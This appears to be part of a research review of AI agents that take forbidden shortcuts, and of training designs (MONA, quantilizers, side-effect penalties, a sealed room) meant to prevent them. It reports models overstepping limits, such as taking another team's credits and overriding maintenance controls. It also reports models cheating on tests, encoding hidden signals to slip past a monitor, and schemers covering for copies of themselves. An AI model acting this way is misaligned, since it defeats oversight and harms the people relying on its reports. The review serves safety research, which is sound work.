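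Models that took a shortcut had usually tried the official procedure first. Language models did most of the transcript review, which confirmed 83 of the 86 shortcut cases. In 74 of those 83, the model had started with the official procedure. In the cloud budget task, for example, the official measures left a shortfall of 500 credits. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

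### Weighing a goal against a harm

Stakes seem to matter when a model can keep its goal only by causing harm. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) combines 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 such conflicts, and studies one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

They first asked the model to compare goals with one another and harms with one another, and used its answers to give each goal an importance G and each harm a severity H. They then asked it to choose between the harm and giving up the goal in each conflict. From the probabilities of its two possible answers, they calculated how strongly it leaned towards harm, D, and fitted a simple formula:

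D ≈ α + β_G × G − β_H × H

The three constants α, β_G and β_H are the same for every conflict. The formula explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts the researchers had not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. Letting the effect of a goal's importance depend on the harm raised the formula's figure only to 59%.

In terms of the pass/fail model, this model's penalty for causing harm grows with the harm's severity, as a developer would want, but a sufficiently important goal can outweigh that penalty.

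The researchers then placed 94 of the conflicts in a simulated mailbox and ran 1,880 trials of each of three versions.

| What the model had to work out | Trials ending in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option | 45.3% |
| Which action would protect the goal | 25.4% |
| The relevant facts as well, by searching the mailbox | 2.8% |

The last figure looks like restraint, but in 84% of those trials the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore split the rate into two parts:

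harmful rate = share of trials that reach a decision × share of decisions that are harmful

If only 16% of trials reached a decision, a 2.8% rate of harm across all trials means about one decision in six was harmful. A model that searches a mailbox better might reach a decision much more often, so a low rate of harm in a weak model is poor evidence that a stronger one would be safe.

When the researchers presented the conflicts as short written scenarios, the model also chose harm more often if it had to issue a command to a tool (73.8% of trials) than if it had to describe its next action (47.8%). Asking a model what it would do may therefore understate how often it chooses harm as an agent. These numbers come from a single model much weaker than those in the July attack. They also depend on another language model's labels, and when one of the researchers checked 30 of the mailbox labels,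 25 were right.

### Clear limits and permitted exits

Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on short problems with contradictory tests. The two loosest sets told the model to write the program and not to modify the tests. Under these instructions, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest set told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. The cheating rate then fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

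Part of this effect probably came from removing an ambiguity. The loosest instructions also told the model to pass all the tests, so it could reasonably have thought that passing mattered more than following the description. Stricter wording helped much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where it reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Letting models stop and report a problem worked better on those tasks. Zhong and colleagues told them to submit a set phrase if they found an error in the task, which would end the run and flag it for a human. Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

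The pass/fail model offers one explanation. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing honestly, and a cheat is worth 0.20 to it after the penalty. If honestly reporting the problem earns 0.25, the agent will report it. But an agent with a 20% chance of solving a difficult but fair task will also report it instead of trying. Zhong and colleagues found that the option to report reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks relatively little.

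However, their instructions included no promise of credit for using the exit. The OpenAI models may have used it because it indicated what the developer wanted in that situation, not because they expected more credit for it than for failing.

*Instrumental Choices* includes a small follow-up on the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most shortcuts and a blocked official procedure. Each model had nine runs per condition.

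| Addition | Gemini 3.1 Pro: runs with the shortcut | Gemini 3 Flash: runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| A reminder to report obstacles and not break policy | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| The specific limit, stated in the prompt | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| A permitted report that counts as finishing the task | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Each addition reduced the total from 13 to 4 out of 18. The samples are too small to show which addition works best, but with the permitted report, 14 of the 18 runs also ended with a record of the obstacle that a person could act on. An exit doesn't help if the agent uses it too late. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro overrode the maintenance controls, completed the rollout and only then filed the report.

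Clear instructions do not always help. In *BAITBENCH*, stating a rule about valid solutions had only a small average effect, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8.3 percentage points more often with the rule than without it. Vaid told agents that a test was faulty after they had seen a teammate's cheat pass it. The share that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Clear instructions also did not stop the agents in the July attack.

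### OpenAI's production set-up

OpenAI's largest reported reduction came from changing both the software and the instructions a model runs with. After the attack, the company built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, given before any user request) of OpenAI's public products. That prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, while the one for testing research models is shorter and more generic.

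This is evidence that a model's surroundings can greatly change its behaviour without retraining. It also supports the view that the July agents, which ran without the production set-up, behaved worse than a customer's agent typically would.

But "can fall" describes a possible effect, not the average one. OpenAI did not publish the underlying counts or separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software. Its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to the set-up of Codex, its coding agent, in another. A customer who connects the model to different software might not get the same protection. The result also does not show that the model has lost the tendency to break out, because it still does so more often without the production set-up.

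### Low rates and large numbers of runs

A low average rate can still produce many incidents over enough runs. Suppose agents take a seriously out-of-scope action in 1 run in 1,000. In 10,000 independent runs, we would expect about ten cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. *Instrumental Choices* used 210 runs in each condition. A researcher who tested the same agents in that many runs would have an 81% chance of seeing none.

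The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that 1% of a developer's tasks are impossible, and that agents break out in 10% of runs on those tasks and never on the others. The overall rate is then 0.1%. If the developer runs the same agents on a benchmark where 22% of the tasks are impossible, the rate rises to 2.2%, which is 22 times the earlier average.

These calculations assume that one agent's behaviour does not affect another's. If each case instead leads on average to r further cases, and r is less than 1, ten initial cases grow to a total of 10/(1 − r), which is 20 when r = 0.5 and 100 when r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the behaviour can keep spreading until there are no more agents for it to reach.

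In Vaid's experiments, 4% of agents cheated when they could see only honest work by their teammates, but 94% did after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nobody had labelled any cheats as accepted. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

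Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others also cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

The overall participation rate in the July attack was low, but almost all the agents already established on the message board took part. The harm depended more on a few shared discoveries, such as working credentials, than on the number of agents.

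A safeguard that makes the first break-in 100 times less likely would cut the expected number of initial break-ins from ten to 0.1, so usually there would be none. If one did occur, the damage would depend on how readily other agents followed, which OpenAI's 100-fold figure does not measure.

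## Training agents on short horizons

OpenAI's production software and prompt restrain a model without changing what it learned in training. A developer could instead change which actions training reinforces. If an agent takes over a machine early in a task and passes the task at the end, ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the takeover. Myopic training is meant to keep the later pass from reinforcing that earlier action.

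### What a shorter horizon changes

Number the steps of an episode from 1 to T, and let r(i) be the reward that arrives right after the action at step i. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits that action with every reward from then on, multiplied by the discount factor γ once for each step of delay:

credit(i) = r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) × r(T)

Myopic training counts only the rewards inside a window of h steps:

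credit(i) = r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + … + γ^(h−1) × r(i+h−1)

With h = 1, only the immediate reward counts. In the pass/fail model, γ described how much weight an agent itself gives to later results. Here, γ and h are parameters of the learning procedure and affect which actions it makes more likely.

Suppose the date-sorting agent opens the grader's files without permission at step 10, copies the answers at step 45 and passes at step 50, for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, ordinary reinforcement learning gives opening the files credit of 0.67. With a window of 20 steps, opening the files gets no credit, so the pass does not directly make the agent more likely to open them again. Copying the answers still gets credit of 0.95, because the pass comes five steps later.

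Rewards outside the window can still have an indirect effect if the window is longer than one step, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025). For example, the credit for step 10 includes the reward at step 11, and what the agent does at step 11 depends partly on rewards beyond step 10's window. A longer window usually brings higher scores and more opportunities to cheat, but not always. *MONA* includes an example in which looking one step ahead earns a total of 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

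A very short window also removes the credit for useful preparation. If the agent reads the documentation at step 3 and this leads to a correct repair at step 30, training with h = 1 does not reward the reading.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, fill this gap with an overseer's judgement. Their method, MONA, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits each action with two things:

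credit(i) = immediate reward(i) + approval(i)

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a hand-written rule, but must not base the estimate on what the action later led to.

During training, the agent works through the task as usual, and the overseer scores each action. The training software then cuts the run into single steps, each ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, such as the output of a command. The software adds the overseer's approval score to each step's reward and updates the model as if every step were a complete episode. Passing at the end of the task therefore reinforces only the final action.

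In a blog post, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways training can make an agent look ahead. One is to pass later rewards back to earlier actions, which can teach the agent any plan that scores well. The other is to reward actions that a human overseer expects to be useful later. MONA uses only the second, so an agent can still learn long plans, provided each step looks sensible to the overseer.

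The method targets reward hacks that take two or more steps, none of which would earn the high score alone. The overseer can withhold approval from a step without recognising the hack. For example, they might see no good reason for the agent to open the grader's files, even if they have not worked out what it might do with them.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

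### An agent that writes its own tests

Suppose an agent has to write ten tests for a sorting program and then write the program. A language model gives up to 0.1 for tests that are valid and correct, and the program earns up to 1 for the share of tests it passes. The agent can write varied tests, 70% of which its program will pass, or repeat one easy test that the program is certain to pass. With γ = 1, the credits are as follows.

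| | Varied tests | One easy test, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer easy tests or harder ones, because the overseer here checks only whether the tests are correct. An overseer who wants better tests has to reward variety.

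Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 649 programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. They trained ten agents with each method, using the same rewards for both.

After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked for a sorting program wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary agents scored higher on the tests they had written, but MONA agents did better on a separate set of good tests. MONA agents also tried writing easy tests during training, but the training did not reinforce this.

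### Hidden reasoning and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

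The ordinary agents scored almost perfectly without alerting the monitor. They had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, one agent described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

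The monitor did not cause the ordinary agents to hide their reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning it.

The third experiment used Camera Dropbox, a simple game on a 4×4 grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gains 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push in both. The researchers used the expected future score of an agent that already played as intended as the approval.

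MONA varied the window from one step to the whole 50-step episode. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended when the window was short and cheated when it was long. With random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer window to do the task well, but some window lengths still gave good results without cheating. MONA also retrained an agent that initially cheated every time.

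In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) repeated the simplest version of this experiment and checked the published results for a version that trains a neural network. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with estimates from two small models, one trained to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating.

| Training method | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
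| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that MONA prevents cheating with an imperfect overseer. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can barely do the task may also be unable to cheat. One of the two models had also learned to recognise the cheat, and MONA is supposed to make recognising it unnecessary.

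The original experiments give good evidence that removing the credit for later rewards can prevent cheating that depends on that credit. They give much weaker evidence about long tasks, because both experiments with language models had only two steps. The researchers also designed all three experiments to encourage cheating. They tried an auction game in which two agents could have colluded, but ordinary training never produced stable collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

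### Approval based on results

An overseer could judge actions better by checking what happens next, but this can bring the cheating back. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a copy of the model, which they did not train, and used the score of the copy's decision as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the decision that matched the applicant's nationality.

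Forecasts can cause the same problem. If the overseer uses a prediction market to forecast how well a loan decision will score, traders may notice the hidden clue and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and scores every action by it is using ordinary reinforcement learning.

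The safest option is for overseers to approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves. This limits the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful an action looks if the agent continues the task, because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have produced.

### What MONA leaves unsolved and what it costs

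MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that some agents in the programming experiment wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. A penalty for long programs removed the reward advantage of doing this.

The size of a step therefore matters. If every command is a separate step, opening the grader's files and copying the answers are two steps, and the agent gets no credit for the first when the copied answers pass. If the agent can do both in one script, the overseer has to spot the cheat by reading the script. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough that it can be evaluated accurately and cannot do unacceptable harm on its own, but they do not know how small that is for very capable agents.

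They also do not guarantee that short-horizon training prevents cheats, even those that take many steps. The overseer might judge each step of a harmful plan to be the best choice, or the first step might earn a reward for some other reason. They consider it much less dangerous for an agent to come across a cheat this way than for training to search for one.

Judging each step also takes more work, because an agent that runs 500 commands needs 500 judgements, where ordinary training might need a single score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful labelling. It also warns that every component added to a reward gives the agent something new to exploit.

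MONA can also make an agent less capable, because the overseer may not recognise a good but surprising action. The program AlphaGo, playing against the Go champion Lee Sedol, made a move that top players first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move. They prove that MONA can find the best possible strategy, but only if the overseer's approval accurately reflects how good each action is.

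For these reasons, they advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA on that year's systems and to improve monitoring first. One of them commented on the blog post that there was not much serious reward hacking yet. The high cheating rates and break-ins of 2026 weaken that argument for waiting, but they do not reduce MONA's drawbacks.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar view of the drawbacks. They wrote that a very capable agent could still exploit approval, but that myopic training greatly reduces the opportunities for reward hacking. They gave no figure for the loss of performance and called for more experiments to measure it and to test whether such methods can compete with ordinary training. Four of MONA's seven developers contributed to this assessment, so it is not independent.

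### Why the agent's goal may still be long-term

MONA shortens the training horizon, but the agent's own goal may have a different horizon. Suppose an overseer approves when the date-sorting agent leaves a clear note for the next engineer. The agent may want approval for this step, well-kept code for years to come, or the engineers' trust so that it can get more access later. With any of these goals, it would write the same note and receive the same approval and training update.

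An agent's actions alone don't show whether it is myopic. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. In the post's button example, a developer who sees only that the agent didn't press the button cannot tell whether it is protecting its reward in the next episode or has the myopic goal of not pressing the button.

The post also discusses an agent whose goal is to do well in training. Such an agent would score highly whatever the developer intended, but the post describes it as unlikely in practice because its goal seems more complicated than most of the objectives that developers train for. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues make such an agent look more plausible, since o3 became more responsive to its grader's preferences during training.

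MONA might even encourage long-term goals. To earn approval, an agent has to work out which actions will be useful many steps later, and if Carlsmith is right, training models to plan for the long term makes long-term goals more likely. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent's goals can differ from its reward. They describe an agent that reasons about its own goals and uses a single action to commit its later selves to them. MONA does not reward this, but training might still select such an agent because it is good at its tasks in other ways.

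Developers can also reintroduce a longer horizon without changing the training formula. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post from 2023, describes a hypothetical set of 100 models that collect stamps. Training updates each model every 10 days, but every 50 days the developer replaces the 50 worst models with copies of the 50 best. A model that spends the first 10 days preparing is more likely to survive this selection if the preparation helps it collect more stamps later. The post cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which adding a similar outer loop of selection sometimes made models less myopic. A developer who trains several agents with MONA and keeps the one with the highest pass rate would similarly be selecting for final results.

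A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argued that rewarding the right behaviour is unlikely to be enough to make an agent myopic. The commenter expected that developers would also need training methods that act on a model's internal workings.

### Why one long episode is not a short horizon

Training that scores each run separately, and gives no credit for what happens in the next run, matches what Demski calls episodic myopia. Within a run, though, it is ordinary reinforcement learning, because every action back to the first gets credit for the final score. The Camera Dropbox experiment used a window of one step for MONA and a window of the whole run for ordinary training. A four-day run with one score at the end is therefore the opposite of MONA, even if nothing after the fourth day counts.

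*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, warns that rewarding only the final state of a long task leaves the steps in between unconstrained. In OpenAI's timestamp task, for example, the reward for finishing the task also reinforced taking over the machine. Under MONA, the takeover would have earned credit only if the overseer had approved of it as a way to change a timestamp. Cutting the agent off from the outside world until the episode ended would not have stopped the takeover from being rewarded, because the machine was part of the test environment.

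The incidents of summer 2026 do not test MONA. In the training cases OpenAI described, the reward depended on the finished task. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, so it shows how trained agents behaved, not what step-by-step approval would have taught them. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, including some faulty ones, rewarding one copy for its final score and the other for step-by-step approval. Researchers could then give both copies impossible tasks in a simulated network and compare how often each broke into other systems and how many fair tasks each completed.

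## Designs that limit effort, side effects or contact with the world

Short-horizon training changes what an agent learns from a reward. Researchers have also proposed changing how an agent chooses its plans or the environment it works in. A bounded goal doesn't limit how hard the agent searches for a better plan, how much it alters the world while pursuing the goal, or what it interacts with outside the test. Each of these designs tries to add one of those limits.

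### Accepting a plan that is good enough

The agent in the pass/fail model is a maximiser, which always picks the plan with the highest value. A satisficer accepts any plan whose value reaches a threshold. Suppose the date-sorting agent is not reluctant to break rules, and that an honest repair passes 95% of the time while breaking into the grader passes 99%. A maximiser breaks in for the extra four percentage points. A satisficer with a threshold of 90% has no reason to prefer the break-in, because both plans meet the threshold.

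But it has no reason to avoid the break-in either. Its choice between two acceptable plans depends on something outside the rule, such as which plan it thinks of first. If one of the stored answers is wrong, the honest repair passes only 2% of the time, so the break-in is the only acceptable plan. Lowering the threshold to 2% would make the honest repair acceptable, but on a fair task it would also make careless work acceptable.

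A satisficer accepts any plan whose chance of success clears a threshold. An agent that tries to be as sure as possible of ten passes out of ten is still a maximiser, even though the result it aims for is capped. A satisficer can stop checking its work once it is sure enough, but nothing requires it to, because a plan that adds ten more checks and takes over the machine also clears the threshold. If its doubt is about the grader and not the program, the only plans that clear the threshold may be ones that affect things outside the program.

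A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the job, since maximising is a very effective way to do well enough. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Jessica Taylor's work by the research institute MIRI, discusses this objection and describes Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer.

### Sampling from trusted behaviour

A quantilizer starts from a trusted set of behaviours, each with a probability. For the date-sorting task, the set could be everything human engineers might do when asked to repair the program. The quantilizer ranks these behaviours by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

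Let D(a) be the probability of behaviour a in the trusted set and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind the safety guarantee:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Suppose q = 0.01 and engineers would break into another company's servers in 1 of every 1,000,000 attempts at the task. In the worst case, all of these break-ins score in the top 1%. Throwing away the other 99% makes each remaining behaviour 100 times as likely, so the chance of a break-in rises to 1 in 10,000. The expected harm of any other kind is also at most 100 times that of the trusted set, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

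The guarantee also holds on impossible tasks. A maximiser with no reluctance to break in would always do so, but this quantilizer breaks in at most once in 10,000 runs and otherwise submits work that fails.

The drawback of a quantilizer is that it can't do much better than the behaviour it samples from. Suppose 1 trusted attempt in 1,000 solves a hard task honestly, and the agent can tell which attempts will succeed.

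| q | Chance of solving the task | Highest possible chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Here, each tenfold increase in success allows a tenfold increase in risk. Shah and colleagues did not expect the benefits of designs that optimise less strongly to outweigh their drawbacks, because these designs limit all of an agent's planning, including the harmless part.

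The risk also builds up over many choices. If each run has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in, a developer who launches 20,000 agents should expect up to two. If the agent samples each step separately, instead of a whole plan, the factor of 100 can apply at every step. A three-step break-in could then become 1,000,000 times as likely, so a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 would become a near certainty. Carey avoids this by treating the agent's whole strategy for a game as one choice. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

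The guarantee depends on the trusted set. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this set to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be safe, but also asks where trusted distributions would come from. Recordings of engineers are expensive, and may contain few good attempts at a task that most engineers can't do. A language model's own attempts cost little, but GPT-5 cheated in 76% of its runs on one set of impossible tasks. With q = 0.01, the guarantee no longer limits how often the agent cheats if even 1% of the trusted attempts involve cheating.

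It is also hard to know how small q can safely be. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can tell in advance at what point pursuing an imperfect goal harder starts to do damage.

Carey shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the score can leave out. For example, an engineer who stops to warn a colleague about a serious fault may score lower on the test, so a quantilizer would tend to discard that behaviour. If the unmeasured good and harm both have no limit, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

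Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than such agents in all three games on the measure the designer cared about. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These included a pinball game, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied.

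The idea is also hard to apply to language models, because how to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. A developer can approximate a quantilizer without training one by running 100 attempts from a trusted model and keeping the best. An agent's attempts have real effects even if the developer discards them, but if each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing serious harm, the total risk from 100 attempts is still only about 1 in 10,000. The main drawback is that the developer pays for 100 attempts to get one answer.

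### Penalising side effects

A side-effect penalty gives the agent a reluctance that grows with how much it changes, without requiring the developer to list every possible harm. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a version called attainable utility preservation. It adjusts the reward R for taking action a in situation s:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

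Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Q_i measures how well the agent could go on to achieve another goal i. The sums run over a set of these goals, which can be random. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The formula penalises an agent for becoming either less or more able to achieve goals. Smashing a vase makes it less able to achieve any goal that involves the vase, while taking control of a server makes it more able to achieve many goals. If the formula counted only losses, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on preserves its abilities. Because it also counts gains, the penalty directly discourages agents from acquiring resources and keeping themselves running, which instrumental convergence predicts they will try to do.

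Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid games, each with its own side effect, such as disabling an off-switch or pushing a crate into a corner where it gets stuck. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the game avoided all five side effects, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent avoided two. The method worked with just five random goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one random goal in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead.

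The results depend heavily on what the agent's actions are compared with. In one game, the agent gets its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty is based on a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment fixes this, but can miss delayed effects. In the off-switch game, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with being switched off. The simpler version of the agent, which did not plan ahead with a model, disabled the switch because the penalty was so small.

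The weight λ is also hard to set. When it is small, the side effects return. When it is above 1, the agent never finishes these games. Finishing ends the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any other goal, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative.

A deeper problem is that the penalty depends on changes in the agent's own abilities, not on other people's losses. Reading the grader's stored answers or copying a customer's private data may leave the agent about as able to pursue random goals as before, so the penalty for either would be close to zero. The penalty for stealing a login that opens many systems would be much larger.

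Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the original method requires calculating the best achievable result for every extra goal, which is much harder on the open internet than on a grid. They replaced those calculations with scores from weaker overseers. In trials on software tasks and text games, the resulting penalty restrained a deliberately misaligned agent and reduced unethical actions. This is evidence that penalizing departures from a cautious default can work on language-model agents, but the trials don't show whether measuring an agent's abilities would also work.

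### Sealing the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that leaves the agent free to maximise reward but is meant to make the outside world useless for that purpose. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, replies and gives it rewards. It maximises only the reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

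Suppose this agent could persuade the operator to take over a bank on its behalf. The operator can't start until the door opens, and by then every reward in the episode is final. The takeover therefore can't increase the agent's reward, however capable the agent is. The agent could still seek power inside the room, for example by manipulating the operator into giving higher rewards.

The agent also has to believe that the outside world is useless to it, and it may not learn this from experience alone. It might suppose that its real reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that it could trick the operator into getting somebody to alter that number later. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the true one does. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour theories that need less memory to predict what happens during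 an episode. A theory that leaves out the outside world until the door opens should need less memory.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| No information leaves the room while the door is shut | Otherwise the agent could cause outside events that affect its reward in time |
| Nobody has tampered with the computer | Otherwise the agent might not be running the algorithm in the proof |
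| The true theory of the world is among those the agent considers | The agent's predictions then become accurate as it learns |
| Accurate theories in which outside events can pay off need more memory than the truth | The agent then eventually rejects them |

Given these assumptions, the chance that the agent eventually stops having any reason to influence the outside world approaches 1 as its preference for low-memory theories gets stronger. The proof does not cover the episodes before that point. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, but they offer this only as an intuition. To support the memory assumption, they compare game-playing agents and find that those for larger environments used more memory. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

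Nobody can run this agent as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over, whereas MONA has already been used to train language models. But developers can copy the arrangement of the room, and a sandbox is a rough attempt to do so. When a sandbox leaks, the first assumption fails. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could reach the internet during their episodes, so anything they learned there could help them pass before the episode ended. An agent that cares about nothing after the episode has as much reason to use such a leak as any other agent, because this design relies on isolation to restrain the agent, and the short horizon only makes that isolation sufficient.

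The timing of the score matters even without a leak. The agent in the room receives all its rewards before the door opens. But many tests grade the work after an agent has stopped, which gives the agent a reason to influence whatever happens between its last action and the score.

The room Cohen and colleagues sketch is far stricter than a software sandbox. It is a glass box inside two layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with explosives that destroy the whole set-up if the pressure changes. They think a large company could afford it, but an agent inside could not download a software package or book a flight. It could only advise the operator, and its reward would depend on whether the advice convinced the operator, not on whether the advice was correct.

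## Whether agents with short-term goals would deceive, collude or seize control

The sealed room makes an agent safe by cutting it off from the world, but agents that do useful work need access to tools, networks and people. Outside the room, safety depends on what a short-term goal gives the agent reason to do.

### Reward-seekers, fitness-seekers and schemers

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* lists three conditions for scheming. The model must understand its situation, including that it is in training. It must have a goal that extends beyond the episode. And it must conclude that scoring well now will serve that goal by helping it or other AIs gain power. A reward-seeker may meet the first condition, but its goal ends with the episode, so it doesn't meet the second.

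Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could just as plausibly produce close relatives of the reward-seeker. One aims to have each single action reinforced, regardless of the rest of the episode. Another, the influence-seeker, aims to be the version of the model that does the work once developers deploy it, and will give up reward to get there. All of these are fitness-seekers, and they need less reasoning than a schemer, which has to keep checking whether good scores still serve its long-term plan. During training they always do, so the check never changes the schemer's behavior and might disappear.

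The table compares idealised cases. Redwood expects real models to have mixed motives.

| Agent | What it wants | Truthfully offered full reward for misbehaving | Set to monitor a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level seeker | Reinforcement of its current action | Takes it | Probably reports misbehaviour |
| Reward-seeker | A high score on this episode | Takes it, if it believes the offer | Probably reports misbehaviour that developers could recognise |
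| Influence-seeker | To do the work in deployment | Declines, so that developers don't replace it | May stay silent, because a report could get the model withdrawn |
| Schemer | Power for a long-term goal | Declines | Likely to cover for the copy |

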